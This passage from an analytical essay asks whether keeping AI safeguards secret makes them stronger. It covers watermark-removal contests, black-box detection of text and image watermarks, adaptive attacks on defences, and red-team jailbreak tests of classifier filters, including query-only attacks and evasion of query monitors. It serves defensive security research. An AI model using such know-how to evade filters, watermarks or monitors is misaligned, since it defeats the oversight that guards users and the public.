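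The preface to the same volume offers a possible explanation for why disclosure made so little difference to removal. A detector's decision region is the set of images in which it finds the mark. If the edge of this region has a simple shape, an attacker who knows the design can calculate the nearest point outside it. If the edge is very irregular, knowing the design helps less, and the attacker has to explore the edge by testing images, which someone who doesn't know the design can do as well. The preface suggests that knowing the algorithm is a significant advantage only when the edge is simple.

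BOWS could not confirm this, because it tested only one watermark. Confirming it would have required at least one watermark with a simple decision region and one with a complicated region, each attacked by some people who knew the design and some who did not. If the suggestion is right, secrecy adds most protection to the simplest detectors. Those detectors may also be the easiest to work out from a series of their answers. The methods that Craver's group developed after the contest rely on the detector having a geometrically simple region.

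### "Erasing the Invisible"

BOWS always gave entrants the hidden version first, so anyone attacking the published watermark could also draw on months of practice. "Erasing the Invisible", the 2024 NeurIPS contest, avoided this by running a black-box track, which hid the method, at the same time as a beige-box track, which named it. According to the contest's website, the black-box track reflects the common industry practice of keeping watermarking methods confidential to protect them.

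Hiding the method did not stop the best attackers in the contest, which drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89 percent of images on average while keeping the quality high.

The same team, from a university in Abu Dhabi, won both tracks, which had 300 images each. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) gives the final scores of the top three teams in each track. Two teams placed in the top three in both.

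| Team | Marks still detectable, method hidden | Marks still detectable, method known | Loss of quality, method hidden | Loss of quality, method known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi) | 4.3 percent | 3.7 percent | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| SHARIF | 6.3 percent | 12.7 percent | 0.158 | 0.222 |

Quality loss combines several measures of how much the attack changed the picture, and lower is better. The detector's threshold was strict, with a target of one false alarm per thousand unmarked images.

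Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), who trained a classifier to recognise types of image watermark, say in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that the contest shows attackers remove marks more successfully when they know the method. They cite only the winners' paper for this. The winners' detection scores do point that way, but the gap is two images, since 4.3 percent of 300 is 13 and 3.7 percent is 11. If the true rate were 4 percent in both tracks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. The winners also kept the quality slightly higher and had a better combined score in the track where they did not know the method.

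SHARIF had the opposite result, with a much larger gap. It left about 19 marks when the method was hidden and 38 when it was known. Knowing the method cannot have made the task harder, because a team can ignore the information, so the tracks must have differed in some other way. They used different images and marks, and SHARIF may have put more effort into the black-box track, where the first prize was apparently $3,200 instead of $1,200. These differences could also have hidden a real benefit from knowing the method.

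Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from a team that finished fifth among 65 participants. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team removed one known watermark from all 150 of its test images, with a quality loss of 0.130. This shows what a specialised attack can do against a particular mark, but not how the team would have done without being told the mark's name. Other work on specialised attacks, which Bulychev and colleagues also cite, is more relevant to that question than the contest.

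In the black-box track, the winners began by sorting the 300 images by hand into four groups according to visible traces, much as early steganalysts had recognised particular hiding programs. For three of the groups, about two-thirds of the images, they used or adapted attacks they had developed for the beige-box track. The method was not really hidden from them for these images, because even if they did not know its exact name, they could tell which of their existing tools was likely to work. A company that uses a variant of a published watermark should expect attackers to have practised on similar ones.

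The winning team could see no traces in the remaining third of the images, so it had to use a stronger general attack. Shamshad and colleagues found that these images lost the most quality and some fine detail. This is the best sign in the contest that hiding the method can make an attack do more damage to the image. It also suggests that the benefit depends on how hard the watermark is to detect, since withholding the method did little to protect watermarks that left visible traces. The evidence is limited because this watermark might have been harder to remove even for someone who knew exactly what it was.

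Entrants could check their progress only five times a day in each track, compared with thousands of times in the later months of BOWS. The winners still did well, partly because they could practise on images they had marked themselves. A limit on queries is a weaker defence when attackers can build a good enough copy of the problem to practise on.

A more conclusive contest would give every team images with the same marks, offer every team the same prize, and tell a randomly chosen half of the teams which marking method was used. The organisers would also need to stop the teams from talking to each other, which Swire's conditions suggest would be hard outside a contest. They could then attribute any consistent difference between the two halves to knowing the method.

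### Telling attackers that decoys exist

All these contestants knew that the files carried a watermark. The Tularosa study, an experiment in network security, varied whether attackers knew that a defence might exist. The defence was a set of decoys, fake machines that waste an intruder's time or reveal the intruder's presence. In the study, 138 professional penetration testers, whose job is to attack networks with the owner's permission, spent a full day trying to break into a test network (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*).

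Some testers faced a network with decoys and others did not. Separately, the researchers told some of them that there might be deception on the network and said nothing about it to the rest. This made four groups:

| | Told that there might be deception | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys on the network | A true warning | A hidden defence |
| No decoys | A false alarm | No defence and no warning |

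This design measures the value of information better than any of the watermark contests, because the researchers varied the defence and the warning independently. If decoys worked because they were secret, they should have hindered the unwarned testers most.

Using decoys and telling attackers about them had the greatest effect on attackers, compared with the group that had neither decoys nor a warning. A later study, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, examined more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from the exercise. It also found that decoys were significantly more effective when attackers knew about the deception, and it suggests that the effect lasts.

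An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, describes another experiment that helps explain why. In the first phase, decoys worked against a team of expert attackers. In the next phase, the experimenters told the experts in advance that the network contained decoys. The experts became more cautious and suspicious, but no better at identifying or avoiding the decoys. They stayed away from computers running Windows XP and concentrated on those running Windows 7, although both groups included real machines and decoys. Because of the warning, they passed over some real, outdated machines that a defender might be unable to repair.

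This led the researchers to wonder whether the idea of deception might be enough, so in a third phase they warned attackers about decoys that did not exist. The false alarm in the Tularosa study tested the same idea. Such a bluff takes almost no effort, but it would presumably become less effective once attackers discovered that a defender often bluffed.

The most useful secret was which machines were fake, and the warnings did not reveal it. That secret is rather like a key, because it is specific to one network and the defender can change it by moving the decoys. The study is therefore consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, and disclosing that the defence existed even made it work better.

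How far this applies to an AI safeguard depends on whether an attacker who suspects one risks anything by going ahead. An intruder who touches a decoy may waste hours or set off an alarm, so suspecting decoys slows every move. A filter that quietly reports suspicious requests to a human reviewer creates a similar risk for someone trying to misuse a chatbot, and announcing the filter might make some people more careful or deter them. Someone altering a watermarked picture on their own computer faces no such risk, and telling them about the watermark may only alert them that there is something to remove.

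## Experiments that identify a safeguard from its outputs

The winners of the NeurIPS contest sorted many of the marked images by eye. Researchers have also measured how well programs can recognise a safeguard using only what any customer sees.

An outsider can recognize a safeguard because it has to change something. A watermark has to leave a trace in a model's output for its detector to find, and a filter has to affect some decisions to block anything. Different designs change outputs and decisions in different ways, and an outsider can look for those differences without the key, except when the watermark is provably undetectable.

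### Text watermarks

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of text watermark. The tests require only the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers.

Red-Green watermarks make certain words more likely depending on the few words before them, as in the teaching example that favours half the vocabulary. An unwatermarked model also produces some words more often than others, but which ones it produces depends much less on the exact words just before.

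Fixed-Sampling watermarks reuse a list of random numbers, starting at a random place in the list for each answer. The same prompt and the same starting place always produce the same answer, so a list of n numbers allows at most n different answers to one prompt. After N requests, the expected number of different answers is

n × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^N].

If someone requests the opening of a story 1,000 times, a model watermarked with a list of 256 numbers writes about 251 different openings, and one watermarked with a list of 2,048 writes about 791. An unmarked model would be expected to write 1,000.

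Cache-augmented watermarks keep a record of recent word sequences and switch the mark off when one recurs. The model's word choices therefore differ slightly between the first time a sequence appears and later times.

Gloaguen and colleagues applied watermarks from all three families to seven openly available models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They counted a test as positive if an unmarked model would produce a trace that strong less than 5 percent of the time. The table shows how many combinations of model and watermark settings had a positive median run, and the cost of one run at OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

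| Family | Combinations detected | Queries per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | 54 of 56 | About 8,100 | $2.43 |
| Fixed-Sampling | 14 of 14 | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache-Augmented | 21 of 21 | 150 | $0.10 |

Single runs were less reliable than one would infer from the medians. On Llama 2 13B, the cheapest test detected two of the Cache-Augmented settings in only 56 and 62 percent of runs. On unmarked models, the tests raised false alarms in 0 to 10 percent of runs. Someone who does not know the watermark family has to run all three tests. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. Repeating a positive test would cost at most a few dollars more.

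The same data can also reveal some of a watermark's settings. For lists of 256 random numbers, the researchers estimated lengths from 256 to 259. If a company hid both the watermark's family and these settings, the same few thousand queries would therefore reveal both.

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text after the first version of this research was complete, so the researchers could use it to check whether their tests worked on new designs. With one adjustment, the Red-Green test detected SynthID-Text in a typical run on Gemma 7B, a small Google model.

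In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) looked for a trace that all the watermark families share. Some watermarks leave a model's word probabilities unchanged on average across all possible keys. But a company uses only one key or a few, and each key biases the model's word choices in a consistent way that shows up when someone samples the model repeatedly. On Llama 3.2 3B, their measure of this consistency was 0.04 without a watermark and between 0.48 and 0.90 with six of the eight watermarks they tried. The other two needed a second version of the test.

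This approach reveals that a model has a watermark, but not which design it uses. Liu and colleagues found that choosing at random among more keys made the watermark harder to notice, though it often made the company's own detector slightly less reliable. That protection comes from the keys and would still work if the company published the design.

### Tests on commercial models

In laboratory tests, researchers know which models carry a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues did not have that advantage when they ran their three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All nine results were negative, but the models may have had no watermark or one that the tests could not detect. A later negative result on Gemini 1.5 Flash is easier to interpret, because the researchers used the developer interface and Google had said that it watermarked text only on Gemini's website and app. They did not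 test the website, where they would have had to collect thousands of answers by hand.

Anthropic had announced Claude's SynthID-Text watermark, which made a more informative experiment possible in September 2026. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied the Red-Green test to Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never got a positive result. With similar numbers of samples, the same test did detect SynthID-Text on a small model running on the researcher's own computer.

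Desyatirikov found one possible reason by changing one line of the watermark's code on the local model. SynthID-Text does not apply the watermark when a word sequence recurs. If sequences in the user's prompt count as earlier occurrences, the watermark is off at exactly the point the test examines but still active elsewhere. This shows how the test can fail, but not that Anthropic made the same choice.

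A redesigned test measured how much a model's preference for a particular word shifted with the preceding text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was 0.57 for Fable, 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, neither Haiku 4.5 nor Sonnet 5 had a text watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated on certain versions of the text. This could have created a false pattern, so the result was classed as "inconclusive" under rules set before the experiment.

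By November, Anthropic listed both other models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's shift had risen to 0.47, its pattern closely matched Fable's, and it had refused nothing. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's result, but only Anthropic's detector could establish whether the answers carry one.

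An unwatermarked model from another company produced a shift of 0.59 in the redesigned test, so a large shift alone proves little. The best evidence in the audit is therefore the comparison of Sonnet 5 before and after it was watermarked. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they collected answers before the company switched the watermark on, which is impossible for a model that has had one since its release.

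Anthropic had already named its method, so Desyatirikov's difficulties came from undisclosed settings and Claude's behavior, not from secrecy about the method. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that evidence about a family of watermarks is not evidence about a particular deployment. Outsiders cannot inspect how strongly a company applies its watermark, when it turns the watermark off or how it manages the keys. These details can make a watermark harder to recognize even when the method is public.

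An experiment in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) suggests that Nemecek and colleagues go too far when they argue that no outside test could show whether a company gives each customer a different key. A classifier trained on labelled outputs learned to recognise those made with one key-holder's key, even though the keys stayed secret. Its overall accuracy was 97.0 percent. It identified all 100 of that key-holder's outputs but wrongly added 48 from other people, so nearly a third of its positive answers were wrong. Accuracy fell almost to chance when everyone shared a key or the outputs had no watermark, which indicates that the classifier was detecting differences between keys.

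### Naming an image watermark

Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the watermark in a single image without the key or access to a detector. It chose among eight published schemes and "unwatermarked". For each of these nine options, the researchers used 500 images from DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures, and set aside a tenth for testing.

The classifier classified 95.3 percent of these 450 test images correctly, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. On 4,500 images from another collection, MS-COCO, its accuracy was 87.8 percent. It recognised five of the eight schemes at least 96.8 percent of the time, and could usually tell Pixel Seal from Video Seal despite their similar architectures.

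Most of the classifier's mistakes about marked images involved Tree-Ring and ZoDiac, two related schemes that hide a pattern in the frequencies of the noise from which an image generator starts. Of the 500 MS-COCO images with each mark, the classifier labelled 142 ZoDiac images as Tree-Ring and 72 Tree-Ring images as ZoDiac. Counting either name as correct for both would raise the overall accuracy to about 92.6 percent. An attacker who confused the two would still know the general type of watermark, which is often enough to choose an attack.

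The classifier was much worse at recognising that an image had no watermark. It labelled 34 percent of the unmarked MS-COCO images as marked, but only about 2 percent of marked images as unmarked. If one in ten images on a website had one of these watermarks, only about a quarter of the images the classifier flagged would be marked. Provos and Honeyman had the same problem when they searched for hidden messages. The problem matters less to someone who already knows that a company marks all its images and only wants to know how.

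The classifier was less accurate on images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its overall accuracy fell to 76.2 percent, and it labelled 93 percent of the unmarked images as marked. But it still recognised four of the six schemes in this test at least 96 percent of the time. The change of generator mainly reduced its ability to recognise unmarked images, much as an unfamiliar camera can mislead a steganalyst.

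### What detectors and filters have in common

Recognising a design is one way to learn about a safeguard, and imitating its decisions is another. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, point out that watermark detectors and machine-learning classifiers have the same basic structure. Each converts its input into a list of N numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with N dimensions, and gives one of two answers:

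f: ℝᴺ → {−1, 1}.

A boundary separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other, like the edge of the decision region in BOWS. Every answer reveals which side of the boundary an input is on, so similar methods of learning from answers work against both systems.

An attacker who can collect enough labelled examples can train a good imitation of a safeguard, which can make it unnecessary to identify the mechanism. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the detector for Broken Arrows, the watermark from a second BOWS contest. They used 40,000 images, half of them marked with the same key. They then used the imitation to develop an attack that made the mark undetectable in all 250 test images, with an average quality of 39.4 decibels. Their attacker knew which part of the image data carried the mark but not the details of the design.

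A watermark's designer can choose almost any boundary that the detector can use reliably, but a filter's boundary has to fit its training examples. Filters trained on different examples will therefore classify some requests differently, which can distinguish one filter from another. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified four open-source filters from outside in experimental chatbots, with perfect accuracy in several of their tests.

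### Designs outside the list

All the experiments that identify a design start with a list of candidates. Bulychev and colleagues' classifier can only label an image as unwatermarked or as marked by one of eight schemes, so it would mislabel an image marked by a ninth. Eight schemes are also a small part of the field, since *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for image watermarks, covers 32 methods.

This limit gives secrecy little lasting value for published schemes, because anyone can make examples and train a classifier on a longer list. Keeping the mechanism secret could remain most useful for an unpublished scheme, since outsiders have no labelled examples of it. Even if they notice that a company's images share a trace, they may not know what produced it. But the company would still have to avoid designs like SynthID-Text's, which left a familiar trace.

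Layered safeguards can also make the evidence harder to interpret. The image classifier outputs only one name per image, so it cannot fully describe an image with two watermarks. In the audit of Claude, refusals acted as an accidental second safeguard by leaving gaps in the data on the watermark. Secrecy about how the layers interact could therefore slow an outsider down. Using a watermark less often is a poor way to get this benefit. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched Red-Green watermarks off for every second request, their test still detected the watermark in all four settings they tried, while half the answers had no mark for the company to find.

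Editing and compression may hide a scheme's traces too. Bulychev and colleagues' three test sets varied the source of the images, so the reported accuracies do not show how well the classifier would do on compressed or edited copies. The researchers also trained a variant of the classifier with compression, blurring and other changes applied to the training images. It recognised ZoDiac in only 24 percent of the MS-COCO images, down from 63 percent, and Pixel Seal in 80 percent, down from 93. They attribute the drop to the loss of fine detail, although they had also changed other parts of the training. Losing these traces mostly hinders people who find an image online after several rounds of compression. Customers can get fresh images directly from the generator, so it does little to keep the mechanism secret from them.

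### From a name to a successful attack

After identifying a watermark, an attacker must still remove it. Bulychev and colleagues used their classifier's answers to choose a removal attack for each image, then compared the results with those of an attacker who already knew the scheme. The results were close overall, which suggests that hiding which of these eight schemes was used would have added little protection.

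Tree-Ring was a partial exception. Its detector still found 28 percent of the marks in the MS-COCO images, compared with almost none when the attacker knew the scheme. The researchers attribute the difference to images that the classifier labelled as unwatermarked, which the attacker therefore did not alter. But only 62 of the 500 images, or about 12 percent, were labelled this way, so they cannot account for the whole difference.

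Identifying another scheme, RoSteALS, did not enable the attacker to remove its mark. The classifier recognised 99.8 percent of the marked MS-COCO images, but after the attack the detector still found the mark in 99.2 percent. The attack did damage the message that the mark carried, so the owner could no longer read it.

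## Tests of AI safeguards by people who know the design

An attacker who had correctly identified RoSteALS still failed to remove its mark. To find out which other safeguards would also hold up, researchers need adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the particular defence. Machine-learning researchers came to value such tests after many defences that had done well against uninformed attackers turned out to be weak.

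### Defences that only looked strong

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and still leave it readable. Over the following years, spammers and filter designers kept responding to each other. Biggio and Roli call this reactive security, because designers learn only from attacks that have already happened. They want designers to try attacking their own systems before release.

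Much of the later evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier gets it wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had just accepted. All nine were said to work even against attackers with full knowledge of them.

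Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. Automated attacks usually follow a gradient, a calculation of which small change to the input would bring the classifier closer to a mistake. In these seven defences the gradient was missing or misleading, so standard attacks failed, but small changes to the input could still fool the classifier. Once Athalye and colleagues took each design into account, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Four of the seven classified none of the attacked images correctly. One of the other two defences, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, still classified 47 percent of attacked images correctly.

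Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs for developers. One is that attackers who know less about a defence do better than attackers who know more, which suggests that the informed attack is not working properly. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass and still owe its apparent strength to gradient obfuscation.

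In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues again broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

A simple calculation shows how a fixed test can mislead the developer who runs it. Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 attacks on a published list. If future attacks were random draws from the same source, the developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would succeed, since

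(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Real attackers drop what fails and build on what works rather than choosing attacks at random, so the 1,000 successes are weak evidence about the attack they end up using.

If testers don't know a safeguard's design and few of them break it, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have run out of time before working out the design. The developer cannot tell from the results which is true, and may release a safeguard that protects only until somebody leaks the design.

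Adaptive tests can also give attackers too much information. The attackers in Athalye and colleagues' study had the classifier's trained weights as well as its design, and lacked only the random choices that some defences make as they run. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026), a comparison of image watermarks, goes further by giving its best-informed attacker the older scheme's secret key. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the owner to keep the key secret, so a failure under those conditions would not mean that the design had depended on obscurity. A more realistic test of a filter on a company's servers would let people read about the design and send requests, but not see the weights.

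### A filter tested with its design described

Anthropic has run tests of roughly this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that guards Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter is built from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and these examples train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

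Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject, and described the system's architecture to them. Anthropic worries most about these jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. About 183 of the people invited took an active part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000.

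The testers spent more than 3,000 hours (best estimate 4,720) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give, though nine contained more than six answers at that level. One report at first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a mistake in how engineers had connected the filter to the model, which studying the classifiers alone would not have revealed.

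The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, and a filter that strict is much easier to make robust than one people would tolerate. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Those tests included attacks designed to get around classifiers, but no one adjusted the attacks in response to this particular filter.

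In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged people to break through its safeguards. It had already published a paper on the method, so anyone could read about it before trying. According to the web page for the challenge, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

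It would be easy to conclude that the prototype was stronger, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. But if such jailbreaks turn up once in every 3,700 hours of work, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is

e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 28 percent.

The two tests also differed in ways that helped the later participants, who could check their progress with an automatic grader. Someone trying to make a weapon would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

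### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses weaknesses in an earlier design that testers had continued to attack. That design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and some attacks exploited this separation. The researchers therefore tried a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It was more robust but cost 50 percent more to run, so they added a cheaper classifier to select which exchanges it should check. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes, and it passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

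Paid testers attacked all four systems. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Running cost (older design = 100) | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073 percent |
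| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038 percent |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036 percent |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050 percent |

The final version clearly needs less computation than the 2025 system. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the older system. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single vulnerability, which testers found in about 1,736 hours of work. If the final version had been no stronger than the older design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. If it had been as strong as the two-stage system, that chance would have been nearly 50 percent. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

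The results also depend on who is testing. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues say the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools to find it.

### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic published much about these filters, including their architecture, training method and an example constitution. But Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details "to preserve system security", and outsiders have neither the trained weights nor the training data. Someone could use the published method to build a similar filter to practise on, but not an exact copy. The 2026 probe is even harder to copy because it reads the internal activity of a model that only Anthropic can inspect.

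This was a beige-box test in the terms of the watermark contests, and the secret weights partly served as a key. Anthropic did not give a second group of testers the same filter without describing it, so nobody knows how much longer testers would have taken if the design had been secret. The 2026 system's design was not even public during its tests, since the paper that disclosed it also reports the results.

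The most serious attack found by outsiders required no knowledge of the design. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that worked against both Anthropic's classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack's only information was whether the filter blocked each request, so keeping the whole design secret would not have made a company any safer from it. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's.

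However, the attack was hard to develop. AISI spent months on it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details and did not release the code.

Other outside tests suggest that filters with published designs can be among the strongest. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, and estimates that breaking them would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI broke the other two for less than $300 each. All the weaknesses were to known kinds of attack, and other companies had already deployed and publicly described defences against them. Four models are too few to establish that openness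 makes filters stronger, and the best-protected ones had also received more than a year of investment. But the result illustrates the benefit to other defenders in Swire's model, because the developers of the weaker models could have copied what the developers of the stronger ones had published.

No developer has an unbreakable filter. UKTN (2025) reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but every system it tested was still vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that people have since got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the US government shut down access to Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called the alleged jailbreak "narrow" in June and maintained that nobody had found a universal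 jailbreak for its Mythos model.

### Watermarks with and without knowledge of the scheme

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, tuned attacks to particular text watermarks whose designs they knew. They had no key, no access to a detector and no text from the target model. They then tested each attack on the watermark it was tuned to and on others not used in tuning it, a comparison that is missing for filters.

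| | Share of texts that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Attack tuned to the same watermark | At least 96.6 percent |
| Attack tuned to a different watermark | At least 94.3 percent |

Most designers had tested their watermarks only against people who did not know how they worked, which Diaa and colleagues describe as a reliance on obscurity. In the tests by Diaa and colleagues, attacks hardly reduced the quality of the text, and knowing the right scheme gained the attacker only about two percentage points. That figure is rough, because the lowest result in each row of the table may come from a different watermark, and it covers only published schemes. They still recommend testing against informed attackers.

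Some attacks on text watermarks use no knowledge of the scheme, as one would expect from Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) compares two of them with a version of Diaa and colleagues' attack tuned to a single known watermark. The two general attacks removed marks more often but preserved the text's meaning less well. The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned attack, which was also tested on watermarks it had not been trained on. Still, the results mean that a company cannot count on an unnamed text watermark being hard to remove.

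Knowing the watermarking scheme matters more for images, mainly because it lets attackers remove the mark with less damage to the image. Bulychev and colleagues chose an attack for each of eight known schemes and compared the results with the strongest general attacks from an established benchmark. For StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal, the informed attacks removed nearly every mark and caused less than half as much visible damage as the general attacks. The benchmark's general attacks did not query a detector, unlike the general attack on the BOWS watermark.

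Two schemes, RoSteALS and ZoDiac, held up much better. No attack of the type that Bulychev and colleagues studied brought either scheme's detection rate below 50 percent, even though the attackers knew which scheme they faced. The strongest general attack barely brought the rate for RoSteALS down to that level. At least in this experiment, neither watermark needed its identity kept secret to survive.

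Results for audio are similar to those for images. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested a watermark called AudioSeal on 1,000 five-second clips in each of several scenarios. Some attackers could train their own copies of the system with the same architecture and training data. Others knew nothing about the algorithm but could obtain marked recordings. Attackers who knew more did better. However, the better-informed attackers had both the architecture and the training data, so a leaked design alone might have helped them less.

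### Limiting queries and suspending accounts

A developer who assumes that attackers know the design can still limit how often they try. AISI ran its attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. It says that so many blocked requests would probably have led to the suspension of ordinary accounts. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day on each account, 660,000 queries would also have taken one person 660 days. But a hundred people sharing the work would need only about a week, so a limit on each account is not enough by itself. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all of a service's traffic instead of judging each exchange separately.

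In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of monitoring with image classifiers. Early versions checked each account's queries for a series of similar ones, which assumed that attackers would not work together. A later system, Blacklight, compared queries across all accounts, but attackers who adjusted to its responses got past it. The researchers then built a defence that also adjusts to the attacker, and it fully withstood the attack that had beaten Blacklight.

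The researchers conclude that monitoring queries is necessary but not sufficient, and that a fixed monitor will eventually fail. Their experiments used images, where similar queries are fairly easy to recognise. Honest chatbot users often repeat or reword their questions, so similarity is a weaker sign of an attack there.

### Randomised decisions and secret keys

Defences that rely on randomness, rather than a hidden design, to be unpredictable have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues broke some defences that randomly changed the image or the classifier each time. They could not predict the changes, but knowing the range of possible changes was enough to break the defences. Popovic and colleagues say that such defences often seem robust mainly because the randomness disrupts the standard attacks used to test them.

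A secret that stays fixed for a while, like a key, has done better. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a key to detect harmful answers. The researchers collected attacks that escaped detection under one key and tried them under others. On average, only 37 percent still escaped, ranging from 24 to 59 percent depending on the pair of keys. Preparing for several keys at once did not help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 escaped four different detectors, and 6 of those 16 (again about 37 percent) also escaped one with a new key.

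A new key gives only partial protection, though. If an attacker has five attacks that each have a 37 percent chance of working under the new key, and their chances are independent, at least one will work with probability

1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90 percent.

Changing the key therefore protects much more if the developer also limits how many times people can try.

### Retraining

Retraining a filter changes what it blocks even if the design stays the same. The 2025 public challenge did not test this protection, because Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study one fixed target. Anthropic says that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the filter and update the classifiers when those people found a weakness. The constitution makes updates quicker because engineers can add a new subject or style of attack to its written rules and generate new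 examples.

Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally became more robust when trained on more examples and more varied ones. In early experiments, they had instead trained a language model on successful jailbreaks, but what it learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They turned to separate classifiers partly for that reason.

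How often a filter changes also matters. Participants in the public challenge needed six days to get through all eight questions. A filter that changed every month would have given them time to succeed, while one that changed every few days might have forced them to repeat some of the work. None of these studies compared schedules. After AISI shared its results, Anthropic and OpenAI developed measures against its attack. But AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because attackers can use the same procedure to search for weaknesses in any new filter.

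## Deployed filters that were hidden, and what became of them

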